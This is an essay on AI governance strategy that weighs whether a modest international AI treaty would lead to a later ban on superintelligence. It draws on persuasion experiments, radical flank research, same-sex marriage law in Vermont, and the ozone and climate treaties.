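Adopting one measure also changes what later measures are compared with. While a town allows all handguns, a total handgun ban is the most extreme option under discussion. Once the town has banned small, cheap handguns, a total handgun ban may become the middle option, between the current law and a ban on all firearms. This is a form of the contrast effect. Activists usually try to produce that effect with an extreme proposal, but here it comes from a law already in force.

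In AI, the argument that small steps make larger ones acceptable applies better to numerical limits than to prohibitions. If a treaty body cut a training limit by a fifth every year, the limit would fall to about a tenth of its original level after ten years. The first cut would make news, but later ones might not. The public might not notice, but the companies that pay for training runs would, and when everyone else is apathetic, those who care most have the most influence. By contrast, moving from an exchange of reports to a ban on superintelligence would look like a large step however many reports governments had exchanged.

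Psychologists have studied a related effect called "foot in the door", in which agreeing to a small request makes a person more likely to agree to a large one. In 1966 Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser published the experiments that gave the effect its name. Macmillan Learning's *The safe-driving sign study* recounts the first experiment, which involved 156 housewives in Palo Alto, California. The large request was to let a team of men spend two hours going through the house and listing its household products. Of the women who heard only this request, 22 percent agreed, compared with 53 percent of those who had answered a few questions about soap some days earlier.

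In the second experiment, the large request was to put a big, ugly "Drive Carefully" sign on the front lawn. Only 17 percent of people agreed when nobody had approached them before, but 76 percent agreed when the researchers had first asked them to display a small sign about safe driving. When the first request was to sign a petition to keep California beautiful, which had nothing to do with driving, about 47 percent agreed. So the first request apparently did more than change people's views on road safety. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who say yes to a first request come to see themselves as the sort of person who does such things.

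Later research found much smaller effects. *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* (Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon, 1984) combined the existing studies and found that, even under the best conditions, the correlation between receiving an earlier request and complying with the later one was only 0.17. If half of all people complied overall, that would mean about 58 percent of people who had received the earlier request complied, compared with 42 percent of those who hadn't. The gap in the sign experiment was 59 points. The effect appeared only with prosocial topics, such as charity. It did not depend on the time between requests, which is mildly encouraging for a strategy that could take years.

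A direct replication of the original study also gave mixed results. *The Foot-in-the-Door Phenomenon 40 and 50 Years Later* reports that the technique worked in Ukraine in 2003 but not in Poland, and that nobody has reproduced an effect as large as the original.

Why the technique works remains unclear. One theory is that people learn who they are from how they act. If so, a more demanding first request should teach them more, but *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* found no such pattern and called the theory seriously flawed. *The Foot-In-The-Door Compliance Procedure* (Burger, 1999) describes six processes that a first request can set off, including commitment and a wish to be consistent, but also reactance, the urge to resist pressure.

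Paying people to agree to the first request seems to weaken the foot-in-the-door effect. In *The Effects of Monetary Incentives and Labeling on the Foot-in-the-Door Effect*, Burger and Caldwell (2003) asked people to sign a petition about homelessness and gave some of them a dollar. Two days later, the paid signers were less willing than the unpaid ones to help with a food drive and less likely to see themselves as altruistic. If anything similar holds for governments, a country that joins an AI treaty in return for access to chips would learn that the treaty was a good deal, which gives it no particular reason to accept a stricter one.

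### Building momentum

In 1991 the US House of Representatives passed the Brady Bill, a gun control measure that the National Rifle Association (NRA) had fought. Supporters celebrated the defeat of a lobby that had seemed invincible and began talking about further controls. Volokh attributes the "momentum" they felt to new information about the lobby's strength. Legislators don't know how many votes they will lose by taking a position, and polls are a poor guide to how voters will feel after months of advertising. When a feared lobby loses, legislators learn that it is weaker than they thought. Activists and donors also revise their estimates, because they prefer to work on causes that can win.

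Gun control also shows that momentum can be short-lived. The Brady Bill became law in 1993 and Congress banned many semi-automatic weapons in 1994, but that ban lapsed ten years later, and national handgun registration never followed.

If AI companies spent heavily to stop a treaty and lost, legislators would have reason to fear them less. If the companies had welcomed the treaty, legislators would learn little about whether anyone could beat them over a compute cap. This is a problem for advocates seeking a moderate first request, because the features that make a treaty easy to win also make the win weaker evidence that the companies can be beaten. If the treaty failed, legislators would see the companies as being as strong as they had feared.

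### Changing who can win

A first measure can create momentum by making a movement look stronger, but it can also change the movement's actual strength. In another of Volokh's examples, half the voters own guns and oppose a handgun ban by 80 to 20, while the other half favour it by 75 to 25. The ban loses, with 52.5 percent against. The legislature then requires costly safety classes for new buyers, and over the years gun owners fall to 40 percent of voters. Each group is still divided as before, but opposition drops to 47 percent and the ban passes. Laws can also create supporters, such as the staff of a new agency, who want it to grow, or the recipients of a new benefit, who will defend it.

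Climate researchers have turned this into a strategy. *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues, 2018) starts from the gap between what countries had pledged under the Paris Agreement and its goal of greenhouse gas neutrality in the second half of this century. Economists tend to recommend a carbon price that rises over time, but carbon pricing has spread slowly because of political and economic barriers. The paper therefore proposes choosing early policies for their ability to remove the barriers to stricter ones. Policymakers would judge a first policy by which obstacle it will have removed in ten years, as well as by how much it cuts emissions now.

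*Overcoming barriers for climate policy*, a release from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, gives an example in which Germany would close a few gigawatts of coal power by regulation in the next few years and link the closures to a higher carbon price in the following decade. The higher price is part of the plan from the start, rather than something campaigners hope the public will come to accept.

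Legal Planet's *Step-by-Step* (2024) argues that the earliest stage of climate policy is often the hardest, because established industries already oppose it and no strong interest group yet supports it. The first policies should therefore focus on creating supportive groups or winning over existing ones. Germany's guaranteed prices for renewable electricity did this by building up a group of panel installers, turbine makers and rooftop solar owners, who benefit from stricter rules on coal.

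An equivalent for AI is hard to find. A treaty would employ inspectors and auditors, and might create a market for chips with built-in monitoring. Those groups would defend the treaty, but not all of them would want it to become a ban. Under a strict compute cap, chip inspectors would still have work, but auditors of the most advanced models would have no new ones to audit. Renewable energy also replaces what coal provides, while a halt to AI development produces no rival industry that sells the same thing. If the first treaty lets development continue, the fastest-growing coalition may be the AI companies and the customers who depend on them. A treaty that slowed the spread of new systems could shrink that coalition, much as the safety classes reduced the number of gun owners.

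Sequencing helps more with trust between states. Legal Planet's *What stands in the way becomes the way* (2018), a post about the research by one of its co-authors, lists among the barriers the fear that other countries will benefit from costly efforts without making their own. The same fear is an obstacle to an AI treaty. A modest agreement that let the United States and China verify each other's compliance would reduce that fear, even if neither public ever heard of it. Of all the mechanisms discussed here, this one probably fits states best, but it depends on the first agreement containing real checks.

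There is some evidence that countries follow such sequences. Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022), in *Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world’s largest emitters*, observe that the idea had become influential with little support beyond case studies. They looked at the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters and found a consistent pattern of policy sequences leading towards carbon pricing, so the evidence is not limited to Germany and California. But the same pattern could appear if governments simply adopted the easiest policies first, even if those policies did not make the later ones any easier.

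### Vermont, from civil unions to marriage

In 2000, Vermont created civil unions, which gave same-sex couples the state-law rights of marriage under another name. It legalised same-sex marriage in 2009. This looks like a clear example of a moderate measure leading to a stronger one.

The sequence began well before 2000. Vermont repealed a law against oral sex in 1977, banned discrimination based on sexual orientation in 1992 and removed the barriers to adoption by same-sex couples in 1996. It also increased the penalties for hate crimes against gay people. In December 1999, the state's Supreme Court ruled in Baker v. State that same-sex couples were entitled to the benefits of marriage, and it cited these laws among its reasons. When the state argued that it could prefer parents of opposite sexes, the court answered that the legislature had already rejected that preference by changing the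 adoption law.

Volokh considers this a clear case of legislation changing judges' attitudes. The court used a hate crime law as part of its argument, though commentators had dismissed as "arrant nonsense" the idea that such a law would lead to the acceptance of gay marriage. He acknowledges that the court might have reached the same result without it. The mechanism also depends on a court that can strike down a law for being inconsistent with other laws. No international court could order the United States and China to adopt a compute cap on the grounds that a treaty they had already signed logically implied one.

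The court left the remedy to the legislature, which passed the civil unions law in April 2000. The law initially provoked a backlash. Opponents campaigned under the slogan "Take Back Vermont", and that November several legislators who had voted for the law lost their seats and Republicans won the state House. But the law survived, and in April 2009 the legislature passed a same-sex marriage bill and overrode the governor's veto. The override passed by 23 votes to 5 in the Senate and 100 to 49 in the House, where 100 was the minimum needed for a two-thirds majority.

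Vermont's civil union law of 2000 could have helped its 2009 marriage law pass in several ways. Vermonters had nine years to see that civil unions did them no harm, which is Volokh's point about experience. The change also looked smaller in 2009 than it would have in 2000, because same-sex couples already had the rights. But the most likely explanation is that the compromise was hard to defend. Once the state treated the two groups of couples alike in nearly everything except the name, opponents had to justify the difference in name. Connecticut's Supreme Court reasoned similarly in 2008, when it held that civil unions were not an adequate substitute for marriage.

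Other causes also contributed to Vermont's marriage law. Democrats regained the Vermont House in 2004 and had large majorities by 2009, in large part because of national politics. Neighboring Massachusetts had allowed same-sex marriage since 2004 without creating civil unions first, so Vermont's legislators could learn from its experience as well as their own. Maine passed a marriage law a month after Vermont did, but its voters repealed it in November 2009 in a kind of referendum that Vermont doesn't have. Nobody can say whether Vermont would have allowed same-sex marriage earlier or later than it did without civil unions.

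The Vermont case also fits the treaty argument imperfectly, because the couples in Baker v. State sued for marriage licences and the legislature gave them only civil unions. The case is evidence that adopting a moderate measure need not prevent a stronger one and may help bring it about. But it arguably supports campaigners asking for the stronger measure from the start.

### A treaty that is only proposed

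Nearly all of this evidence concerns steps that were actually taken. A treaty that governments never sign cannot lower the cost of a compute cap, create an agency with an interest in its own growth, or serve as evidence that the danger is real. If *p*, the chance of adoption, is close to zero, most of Volokh's mechanisms give the argument almost no support.

A government that signs a treaty and never carries it out may be in much the same position as one group in Freedman and Fraser's first experiment. The women in this group agreed to answer the questions about soap, but the caller then said he was only lining up respondents and did not ask them. Later, 33 percent of them accepted the large request, compared with 22 percent of women with no earlier contact and 53 percent of those who had answered the questions. Each group had 36 women, so the difference between 33 and 22 percent is four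 people, which could easily be chance.

Refusing one request could make people less likely to accept the next. *To comply or not comply* reports a field experiment in which researchers asked 30 people to answer 8 survey questions, which almost anyone would accept, and 32 people to answer 50, which almost anyone would refuse. They then asked both groups to answer 30 questions for a different organisation. Those who had refused the first request were less likely than a comparison group to accept the second. Other experiments on the door-in-the-face technique find that people who refuse a request can be more likely to accept a smaller one made immediately afterwards. Neither result is encouraging for campaigners who fail to get a treaty and then ask for a ban, because the ban is a larger request.

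The most favourable evidence that a proposal alone can change opinion comes from another part of Tankard and Paluck's research. In a controlled experiment before the ruling, they told participants that the Supreme Court was likely to decide in favour of same-sex marriage. This raised both participants' own support and their perception of public support. An AI treaty that looked likely to succeed might therefore start to change opinion before anyone signed it. But the participants were hearing about a court whose decision would bind the country within months, and a draft treaty on a campaign group's website gives people no comparable reason to expect change.

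States also differ from the individuals in these experiments. A woman who has put a small sign in her window still remembers two weeks later that she agreed to it. But a government that ratifies a treaty may lose the next election to a party that opposed it, and the new ministers will feel no need to be consistent with their predecessors. The treaty's influence would carry over to the new government mostly through the inspectors, the register of chips, the legal duties and the organisations that have come to depend on them.

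## How a more extreme proposal can help a moderate one

The best-known claim about the Overton window is that an extreme proposal makes a moderate one acceptable. In *The Philosophical Overton Window* (2018), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel gives the example that once Bernie Sanders calls for free college for everyone, paying $10,000 towards each student's tuition may no longer seem extreme. Slow Boring compares the idea to selling soda at a cinema, where an absurdly big "large" makes a medium seem a reasonable upgrade.

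If this contrast effect applies to AI, calls for a ban on superintelligence would make a treaty look mild and so easier to accept. In the treaty argument, the influence runs the other way, and a treaty would make a ban easier to accept later. Both could be true, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The contrast effect also depends on most people seeing a ban as extreme, because a ban they had come to accept would no longer make a treaty look mild.

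In the LessWrong exchange about MIRI's treaty, the commenter dismissed dvd's harsher measures, such as monasteries for AI researchers, as too far outside the Overton window to help. If the contrast effect is real, those measures would help MIRI by making its treaty look mild.

### Experiments with extreme policies

The political scientist Gabor Simonovits tested the contrast effect in six survey experiments, which he published in 2017. Participants saw a moderate liberal policy and a moderate conservative one, and some of them also saw an extreme policy. Reason's *How Political Extremism Sways Presidential Elections and Public Policy*, an article in a libertarian magazine, describes the policies on four issues:

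| Issue | Extreme liberal | Moderate liberal | Moderate conservative | Extreme conservative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immigration | No limits | Somewhat easier | Somewhat harder | Complete ban |
| Welfare | Radical increase | Slight increase | Slight decrease | Abolition |
| Abortion | Always legal | Legal in most cases | Illegal in most cases | Complete ban |
| Federal minimum wage | $15.10 | $10.10 | $7.25 (no change) | $5.10 |

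Among about 4,000 participants, those who had seen the proposal to abolish welfare rated a slight decrease in welfare as more centrist than the others did. Seeing extreme liberal policies likewise made moderate liberal ones seem more centrist. The pattern held on every issue, though the effects were relatively small, according to Reason.

Psychologists call this a range effect, because people judge where an option lies by comparing it with the lowest and highest options. If the only options for the minimum wage are $7.25 and $10.10, then $10.10 is the highest. Adding $15.10 puts $10.10 only 36 percent of the way from the lowest option to the highest. If people judged policies this mechanically, the effects would have been much larger.

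The moderate policy also gained support. The usual explanation is that people prefer whichever policy seems closest to their own position. Suppose a voter stands at 4 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). The voter places the moderate liberal policy at 2.5 and the moderate conservative one at 5.4, so the conservative policy is slightly closer. If an extreme liberal proposal makes the moderate liberal policy look like a 2.8, that policy becomes the closer one, and the voter now prefers it without having become more liberal. Someone at either end of the scale would not switch, and Simonovits expected no effect in a group made up entirely of such people.

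In the first four experiments, participants also placed themselves on the same scale as the policies, and he found no evidence that seeing an extreme policy changed their own positions. People who read a proposal to remove all limits on immigration saw slightly easier immigration as more centrist, but they did not want more immigration than before.

This effect doesn't help people who hope to make the extreme policy itself acceptable. Calling for open borders wins no converts to open borders this way, but it helps people who want slightly easier immigration. Reason magazine infers from the study that people who keep raising an issue can eventually get their ideas "on the table". That may be true, but the experiments don't support it, because they were one-off surveys and the opinions that changed were about the moderate policy.

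However, participants read only short statements of the extreme policies, not arguments for them, and political scientists have generally found that such weak messages do little to change attitudes. A campaign that spends years explaining why superintelligence is dangerous might still change minds. Simonovits's results give what Yglesias calls the mutant version of the Overton window more support than he thought it had, but they don't test Overton's version, which is to argue for a policy on its merits.

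Participants were also comparing two moderate policies on opposite sides of an issue, whereas a government considering an AI treaty may have to choose between the treaty and doing nothing. The experiments don't show how many people would go from opposing a policy outright to supporting it. Contrast can also help opponents of regulation, who can propose abolishing every rule on AI to make a weak voluntary code look centrist. If the public hears both extremes, the advantages may largely cancel out.

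The same effect appears with candidates. *Extreme Candidates as the Beneficent Spoiler* (Chen and Wang, 2019) found in survey experiments in the United States and Taiwan that an extreme candidate made the moderate on the same side look more moderate. Such a candidate can also take votes from the moderate, as in the traditional view of spoilers. Many people believe Ralph Nader did this to Al Gore in the 2000 presidential election. Similarly, a campaign for an AI ban could make a treaty look milder while also attracting donors and volunteers who would otherwise have supported the treaty.

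### Asking for too much first

People also defend extreme demands as an opening bid. In the door-in-the-face technique, someone makes a large request, expects a refusal, and then asks for the smaller thing they wanted all along. It is the reverse of foot-in-the-door, where the small request comes first.

Robert Cialdini and colleagues demonstrated the technique in 1975 at Arizona State University. They asked one group of 24 students to volunteer at a juvenile detention centre every week for two years. After the students refused, the researchers asked them to take a group of young delinquents to the zoo for two hours. Twelve agreed to the zoo trip, compared with 4 of the 24 students in another group who heard only the smaller request.

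Another 24 students heard both requests and could agree to either. Only 6 of them (25 percent) agreed to the zoo trip. If contrast alone explained the technique, hearing about the detention centre should have been enough to make the zoo trip seem easy. Cialdini's team thought reciprocity explained it better. The person asking seems to make a concession by moving to a smaller request, and the student feels obliged to make one in return.

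The technique has replicated better than foot-in-the-door did. Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021), in *Does social psychology persist over half a century*, repeated one of the 1975 experiments in Germany and found similarly high rates of agreement. People who had turned down the large request agreed to the zoo trip more often than those asked only about the trip. They also agreed more often than people who had first received another small request, so being asked twice does not explain the result. In *Do Social Psychology Findings Persist Over Time*, an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Genschow says his team approached 410 people on the University of Cologne's campus and found almost the same pattern as in 1975.

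Voters in a public debate about AI are more like the students who heard about both requests. They hear that some people want a ban and others want a treaty, but nobody has asked them for a ban and then settled for less. The requests also tend to come from different organisations, and Cialdini's team found that the technique failed when a different person made the second request. Similarly, in the survey experiment described earlier, people who refused to answer 50 questions became less willing to answer 30 for another organisation.

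The door-in-the-face tactic might work better in negotiations between governments, because a state that asks for a ban on large training runs and then settles for inspections has made a visible concession. But diplomats know the tactic and may discount an opening demand they think isn't serious.

Agreement may not lead to action either. Medical Xpress (2012) reports that researchers found the technique far less successful at getting people to do what they had agreed to than at getting them to agree. Someone who has refused to lend $500 may be more willing to promise $20, but may still not hand over the money. Governments could likewise sign a treaty as a concession and then fail to enforce it. Even when people do what they agreed to, the person asking gets only what the smaller request was for. The students who agreed to a zoo trip were no more willing to volunteer for two years.

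### Radical groups and their moderate allies

The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect" for the help or harm that a movement's radical wing does to its moderate wing. In 1984 he published a study of donations to American civil rights organisations. According to a review of his work in the magazine Southern Changes, he placed seven organisations on a scale from moderate to radical and collected figures for their income from 1952 to 1970. The National Urban League was the most moderate and the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee the most radical.

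Haines found that white donors gave more to moderate black organisations when there were more radical alternatives, although many people believed that black radicalism had caused a white backlash. The contrast explanation, given in Waging Nonviolence (2022), is that a moderate group seems quite reasonable to anyone who has just encountered an extreme one.

It is hard to tell from donations alone why people gave. Haines admitted that the income records had gaps, and white Americans had many other reasons to give to civil rights groups in the 1960s. Causation could also run the other way, with activists turning to radical tactics when a moderate group is already getting most of the attention and support.

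*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) avoided this problem by using two online experiments with 2,772 people in total. In the first, participants read about an animal rights group whose aims and tactics the researchers varied. The moderate aim was to improve conditions on factory farms and reduce meat consumption, while the radical one was to end all human use of animals for food. The moderate tactics were marches and teach-ins, while the radical ones were blocking traffic, throwing blood and entrails over streets and meat trucks, and sometimes advocating violence.

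Everyone then read the same description of a second group, People Against Cruelty to Animals, which held peaceful demonstrations. Average support for this moderate group depended on what people had read about the first one:

| Tactics of the first group | First group has moderate aims | First group has radical aims |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 4.90 | 5.12 |
| Radical | 5.32 | 5.17 |

In the first experiment, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 5.01 to 5.25 across both kinds of aim. Radical aims had no statistically significant effect on support, but they led people to identify more with the moderate group. In the second experiment, which was about climate groups, radical tactics raised support for the moderate group from 69 to 73 points and made people more willing to attend its events or sign its petitions. The gain in support was small in both experiments, at about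 a seventh of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers vary).

Simpson and colleagues conclude that radical tactics produce the effect and radical agendas do not. The evidence for the first claim is stronger than for the second. When the first group's tactics were moderate, giving it a radical agenda raised support for the other group by 0.22, almost as much as the overall effect of tactics. With around 280 people in each condition, that difference could be chance or a real effect that the experiment was too small to detect. Radical tactics made almost no difference when the first group had a radical agenda.

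Radical tactics lowered average support for the group that adopted them from 3.94 to 2.99, and radical aims lowered it from 4.46 to 2.53. As in Simonovits's experiments, any benefit went to the moderate alternative.

The effect may be smaller in a real campaign, partly because the study's participants read about the two groups one after the other, which Simpson and colleagues acknowledge may favour a contrast effect. If more time passes between the two, people's dislike of the radical group may make them like the moderate one less.

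Markus Ostarek and colleagues reported evidence from a real campaign in a 2024 Nature Sustainability paper. In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the M25, the motorway around London, for a week by climbing onto gantries above the road. Social Change Lab, the research group behind the study, surveyed the same 1,415 people just before and after the protests. The share who supported the goals of Friends of the Earth, a more moderate environmental group, rose from 50.4 to 53.7 percent. Climate Emergency Fund's *CEF Literature Review April 2026* (2026) cites the increase as evidence for the radical flank effect. The Fund pays for disruptive protest, so it has an interest in the question.

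The rise in support for Friends of the Earth is weak evidence on its own, because the United Nations held its annual climate conference during the same fortnight. The stronger evidence is that support rose more among people who became more aware of Just Stop Oil. But people who followed the news closely may have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and climate change in general. Social Change Lab also concedes that asking about the two groups back to back could have made them seem more different.

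However, the protests did not seem to make climate policies more popular. Support for those policies rose between the surveys, but not in line with awareness of Just Stop Oil. If anything, people who became more aware of the group supported the policies slightly less, though that trend could be chance. This result matters more for an AI treaty than the increased support for Friends of the Earth, because treaty campaigners need people to support the treaty itself.

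A larger experiment found no radical flank effect. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement and Climate Mitigation Policies*, a preprint, tested how a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens reacted to protests ranging from a peaceful march to damaging infrastructure. It found that extreme tactics did not increase support for a more moderate climate group and reduced support for climate policies. Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) describes two smaller studies, with 178 Australian students and 511 people in Britain, in which extreme tactics alienated people from the activists but did not appear to harm the wider movement. Samples that small could easily miss a modest harm. The French result is a good reason to doubt that radical tactics reliably help moderates, especially since the gains in the American experiments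 were so small.

Simonovits found that extreme policies helped moderate ones, while Simpson's team found no clear benefit from extreme aims. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because Simonovits asked people to place policies on a political scale and choose between them, whereas Simpson's team asked people how much they supported an organisation. People may judge an organisation mostly by how it behaves. Since a treaty is a policy, Simonovits's experiments are probably the better guide to whether calls for a ban would make a treaty more acceptable.

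### A ban campaign alongside a treaty campaign

PauseAI is a campaign group that wants governments to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems. Some people who favour strict regulation see it as a useful outlier that can move the Overton window for everyone else. They compare it to Extinction Rebellion, which demanded that Britain reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2025, and say this helped make a 2050 target mainstream. That is possible, but the example doesn't show whether the 2050 target would have become mainstream anyway.

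Others reply that the public doesn't see a pause as extreme. One supporter of a pause argued that people are already so worried about AI that even an indefinite pause is a moderate, centrist position. On this view, the extreme position would be stopping AI "by any means necessary", and plenty of ordinary people might find even that reasonable. There is some polling evidence for this reply. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities estimated that 51 percent of Americans would support a pause on AI research and 25 percent would oppose it. YouGov polls found 58 to 61 percent in support, depending on the wording. Regulation was even more popular, with 70 percent saying that a body like the US Food and Drug Administration should regulate AI.

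If most people already think a pause is reasonable, PauseAI can't do much to make a treaty look moderate to them. But people who want a ban may then already have more public support than politicians realise. The disagreement may also be partly about whose opinion counts. A pause could seem moderate to voters but extreme to legislators, in which case PauseAI might still help treaty advocates in meetings with officials. The experiments can't settle this because their participants were members of the public.

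PauseAI also differs from the radical groups that helped moderates in the American experiments because it protests peacefully. Its demand might be radical, but Simpson's team found no clear effect of radical aims on support for other groups. More disruptive tactics might increase the contrast with moderate groups, but they would probably reduce support for PauseAI and could harm its allies.

Even if a ban campaign helps a treaty, it affects only the chance *p* that governments adopt the treaty. It does not show that an adopted treaty makes a ban more likely. In the earlier example of an almost unwinnable treaty, *p* is 0.02, the chance of a ban is 0.20 after adoption and 0.04 after refusal, and a direct request for a ban succeeds with probability 0.05. Doubling *p* to 0.04 raises the total chance of a ban only from 0.043 to 0.046. The treaty route becomes better than the direct request only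 if contrast raises *p* above 0.0625, more than three times its original value.

By making a treaty look moderate in contrast, a campaign for a ban could even reduce the chance of a ban. In the example where adopting a treaty satisfies the demand for stronger measures, the chance of a ban is 0.03 after adoption and 0.04 after refusal. If the campaign raises *p*, the chance of adoption, from 0.30 to 0.40, the total chance of a ban falls from 0.037 to 0.036.

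Proposing a treaty does not make a ban look moderate by contrast. If the debate runs from no limits on AI to a ban, a treaty falls in the middle, and the ban is still the most extreme option. To create that contrast, campaigners would need someone to propose something harsher than a ban, such as dvd's monasteries or the destruction of all existing AI chips.

Adding a treaty could also make a ban look worse. Simon Lermen calls this the "reasonable moderate effect" in *Radical Flank Effect and Reasonable Moderate Effect*. He imagines people exploring a cave as stones begin to fall. Some want to go deeper and others want to leave at once. A third faction proposes helmets and a slower descent, which makes leaving look like the radical option. When a big rock falls, those who wanted to go deeper may put on helmets, though it would have been a good moment to turn back.

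Lermen offers the story as an illustration and has no data on how often this happens. The range effect alone would not produce this result, because the ban is at the end of the range with or without the treaty. But people often avoid the most extreme option when a middle one is available. A legislator who is worried about AI and has to choose between a ban and no limits might reluctantly choose the ban. Once a treaty is available, the same legislator can address the danger without supporting a ban.

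A treaty could make a ban look milder by comparison only if it were adopted, as in Volokh's handgun example, because a proposed treaty leaves the existing rules unchanged.

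## Treaties that were followed by stricter rules, and treaties that were not

Some treaties have become much stricter within a few years of their adoption, and supporters of an AI treaty could cite them as precedents. But a stricter rule that comes after a treaty need not have come because of it. To support the stepping-stone effect, a historical case has to meet three conditions:

- Governments refused the stronger measure before the treaty.
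- The treaty came first.
- The treaty changed what governments would accept, and the change did not come from something else that happened at about the same time, such as a scientific discovery or a cheaper substitute for whatever the stronger measure would forbid.

The last condition is the hardest to check, because governments that are becoming more worried about a danger may sign a weak treaty and then a strict one even if the first had no effect on the second. But if the weak treaty led companies to develop the cheaper substitute, it helped bring about the stricter rule.

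### The ozone treaties

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are chemicals that industry once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foams. In 1974 two chemists argued that CFCs could break down ozone in the stratosphere, which shields people from ultraviolet light. Dugoua (2023), in *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements*, reports that the US Congress legislated in 1977 to ban CFCs in aerosols, and that companies such as DuPont removed them from their sprays. The switch cost very little because pump-action sprays already existed. In 1980 the US Environmental Protection Agency proposed a freeze on other uses but never imposed one.

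Governments also failed to agree on international limits. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted everyone to restrict aerosols, as they had done. The European Community preferred a cap on production capacity, which would have constrained its members little because they had capacity to spare. In March 1985 the two sides settled for the Vienna Convention, which provided for research and the exchange of information and left any limits to later protocols. The limits followed quickly. The table shows what industrial countries had to do about the main CFCs (developing countries had ten more years).

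| Year | Agreement | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | Vienna Convention | No limits |
| 1987 | Montreal Protocol | Freeze at the 1986 level, then cuts of 20 percent by 1993 and 50 percent by 1998 |
| 1990 | London adjustments | Complete phase-out by 2000 |
| 1992 | Copenhagen adjustments | Complete phase-out by 1996 |

The protocol lets its members tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. They first try to reach consensus, and if that fails, a large majority can decide. *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol* reproduces the clause under which such a decision binds every member and normally takes effect six months after members receive formal notice of it. The London adjustments, reprinted in the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), date from 29 June 1990 and came into force on 7 March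 1991. Adding new chemicals to the list is slower because it requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it.

Governments refused limits in 1985, accepted a 50 percent cut in 1987 and accepted a ban in 1990. The first two conditions hold, but the change has two other possible explanations.

The ozone hole could explain why governments accepted limits in Montreal in 1987, even if the Vienna Convention had done nothing to persuade them. British scientists reported severe ozone loss over Antarctica in May 1985, two months after the Vienna meeting. Scientists attributed the hole to CFCs in March 1988, and DuPont announced the same month that it would stop making them. The governments that met in London in 1990 therefore had much better evidence of the danger than those that had met in Montreal.

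The other explanation is that industry already had substitutes, so a ban cost it little. Dugoua quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who wrote that American manufacturers had begun moving to safe alternatives before the agreement.

To test this, she listed the 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs. She counted how many scientific articles and American patents mentioned them each year, and compared the counts with those for industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection to ozone. Few patents or articles mentioned the 14 molecules before 1987, and the number was not growing. By her main estimate, the protocol then increased patents by 400 percent and articles by 500 percent. Comparing the molecules instead with a weighted mix of other chemicals gives increases of about 135 percent for patents and 180 percent for articles.

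The number of patents on CFC substitutes rose gradually after the protocol, and the increase became statistically significant only in 1989. This suggests that companies had not been hiding finished substitutes, because they should have rushed to patent them as soon as the protocol made them valuable. Chemists had known of the molecules for decades, but companies still had to find out how toxic they were and adapt equipment to use them. Some early cuts were easy, since factories could recycle CFCs or use them more efficiently, but refrigeration and air conditioning needed new compounds. In 1987, industry could see how to make a large cut in CFC use but not how to end it.

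Dugoua concludes that Montreal was a modest first step that made later steps cheaper. The 50 percent cut gave companies a reason to do the research, and the research made a ban affordable. This resembles Volokh's example of street cameras, where cost is no longer an objection to using the equipment fully once it has been bought. A government could support the ban in 1990 without being any more worried about ozone than it was in 1987.

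Dugoua's evidence is good, but it can't fully separate the effect of the protocol from that of the news of March 1988, which came only six months after Montreal and gave companies a separate reason to look for substitutes. She finds that patents rose about as much for molecules that did not go into consumer products, so pressure from consumers probably wasn't the cause. But a company that sold only to other businesses could also have read the news and expected stricter regulation. The rise in patents also had little time to influence governments, because it was only about a year old when they met in London. The ozone treaties are still the best example of the stepping-stone effect discussed here, though the protocol probably deserves only part of the credit.

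The protocol also restricted trade in CFCs with countries that stayed out, and threatened to ban products those countries made with CFCs. Dugoua thinks this convinced companies that the limits would last. Downs writes in *Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* that the growth of international cooperation has led many scholars to question the value of enforcement. The ozone treaties give little support to their doubts, because companies had less reason to invest in substitutes if their competitors could move production to a country outside the agreement.

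The CFC limits encouraged companies to find ways to do without CFCs, whereas a compute cap could encourage research that makes the cap less effective. Developers would benefit from getting more ability out of each unit of computation, which might also bring superintelligence within reach of smaller projects. MIRI's draft would therefore prohibit some research as well as large training runs. A treaty that required inspections might encourage more useful inventions, such as chips that can prove what they have been used for. Those would make a strict cap easier to enforce, but they would not replace the computing power developers lost under it.

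### The climate convention

Governments used the same design for climate change. In 1992 they adopted the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change, which aimed to prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. It created regular meetings and left binding limits for later. The United States had refused binding targets during the negotiations, so this case also begins with a major power rejecting a stronger measure.

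In 1997, five years after the UN climate convention, the Kyoto Protocol gave industrial countries binding targets, which would have cut their emissions to about 5 percent below the 1990 level on average. The United States signed it but never ratified it. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, each government chooses its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. Global carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are now more than 60 percent higher than in 1990.

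The difference in cost explains much of this. CFCs were a small group of chemicals with a limited number of uses, whereas fossil fuels still provide most of the world's energy. A modest first treaty could not have made fossil fuels as easy to replace in five years as CFCs were.

The rules for strengthening the treaties also differed. Members of the Montreal Protocol can outvote a country that objects to a stricter limit on a listed chemical. Members of the climate convention have never agreed on voting rules, so they take important decisions by consensus, and a few determined governments can delay the rest. Thompson's *Rational Design in Motion* calls flexibility the most important feature of the climate regime. But flexible rules can become looser as well as stricter, and governments moved from binding climate targets to voluntary ones.

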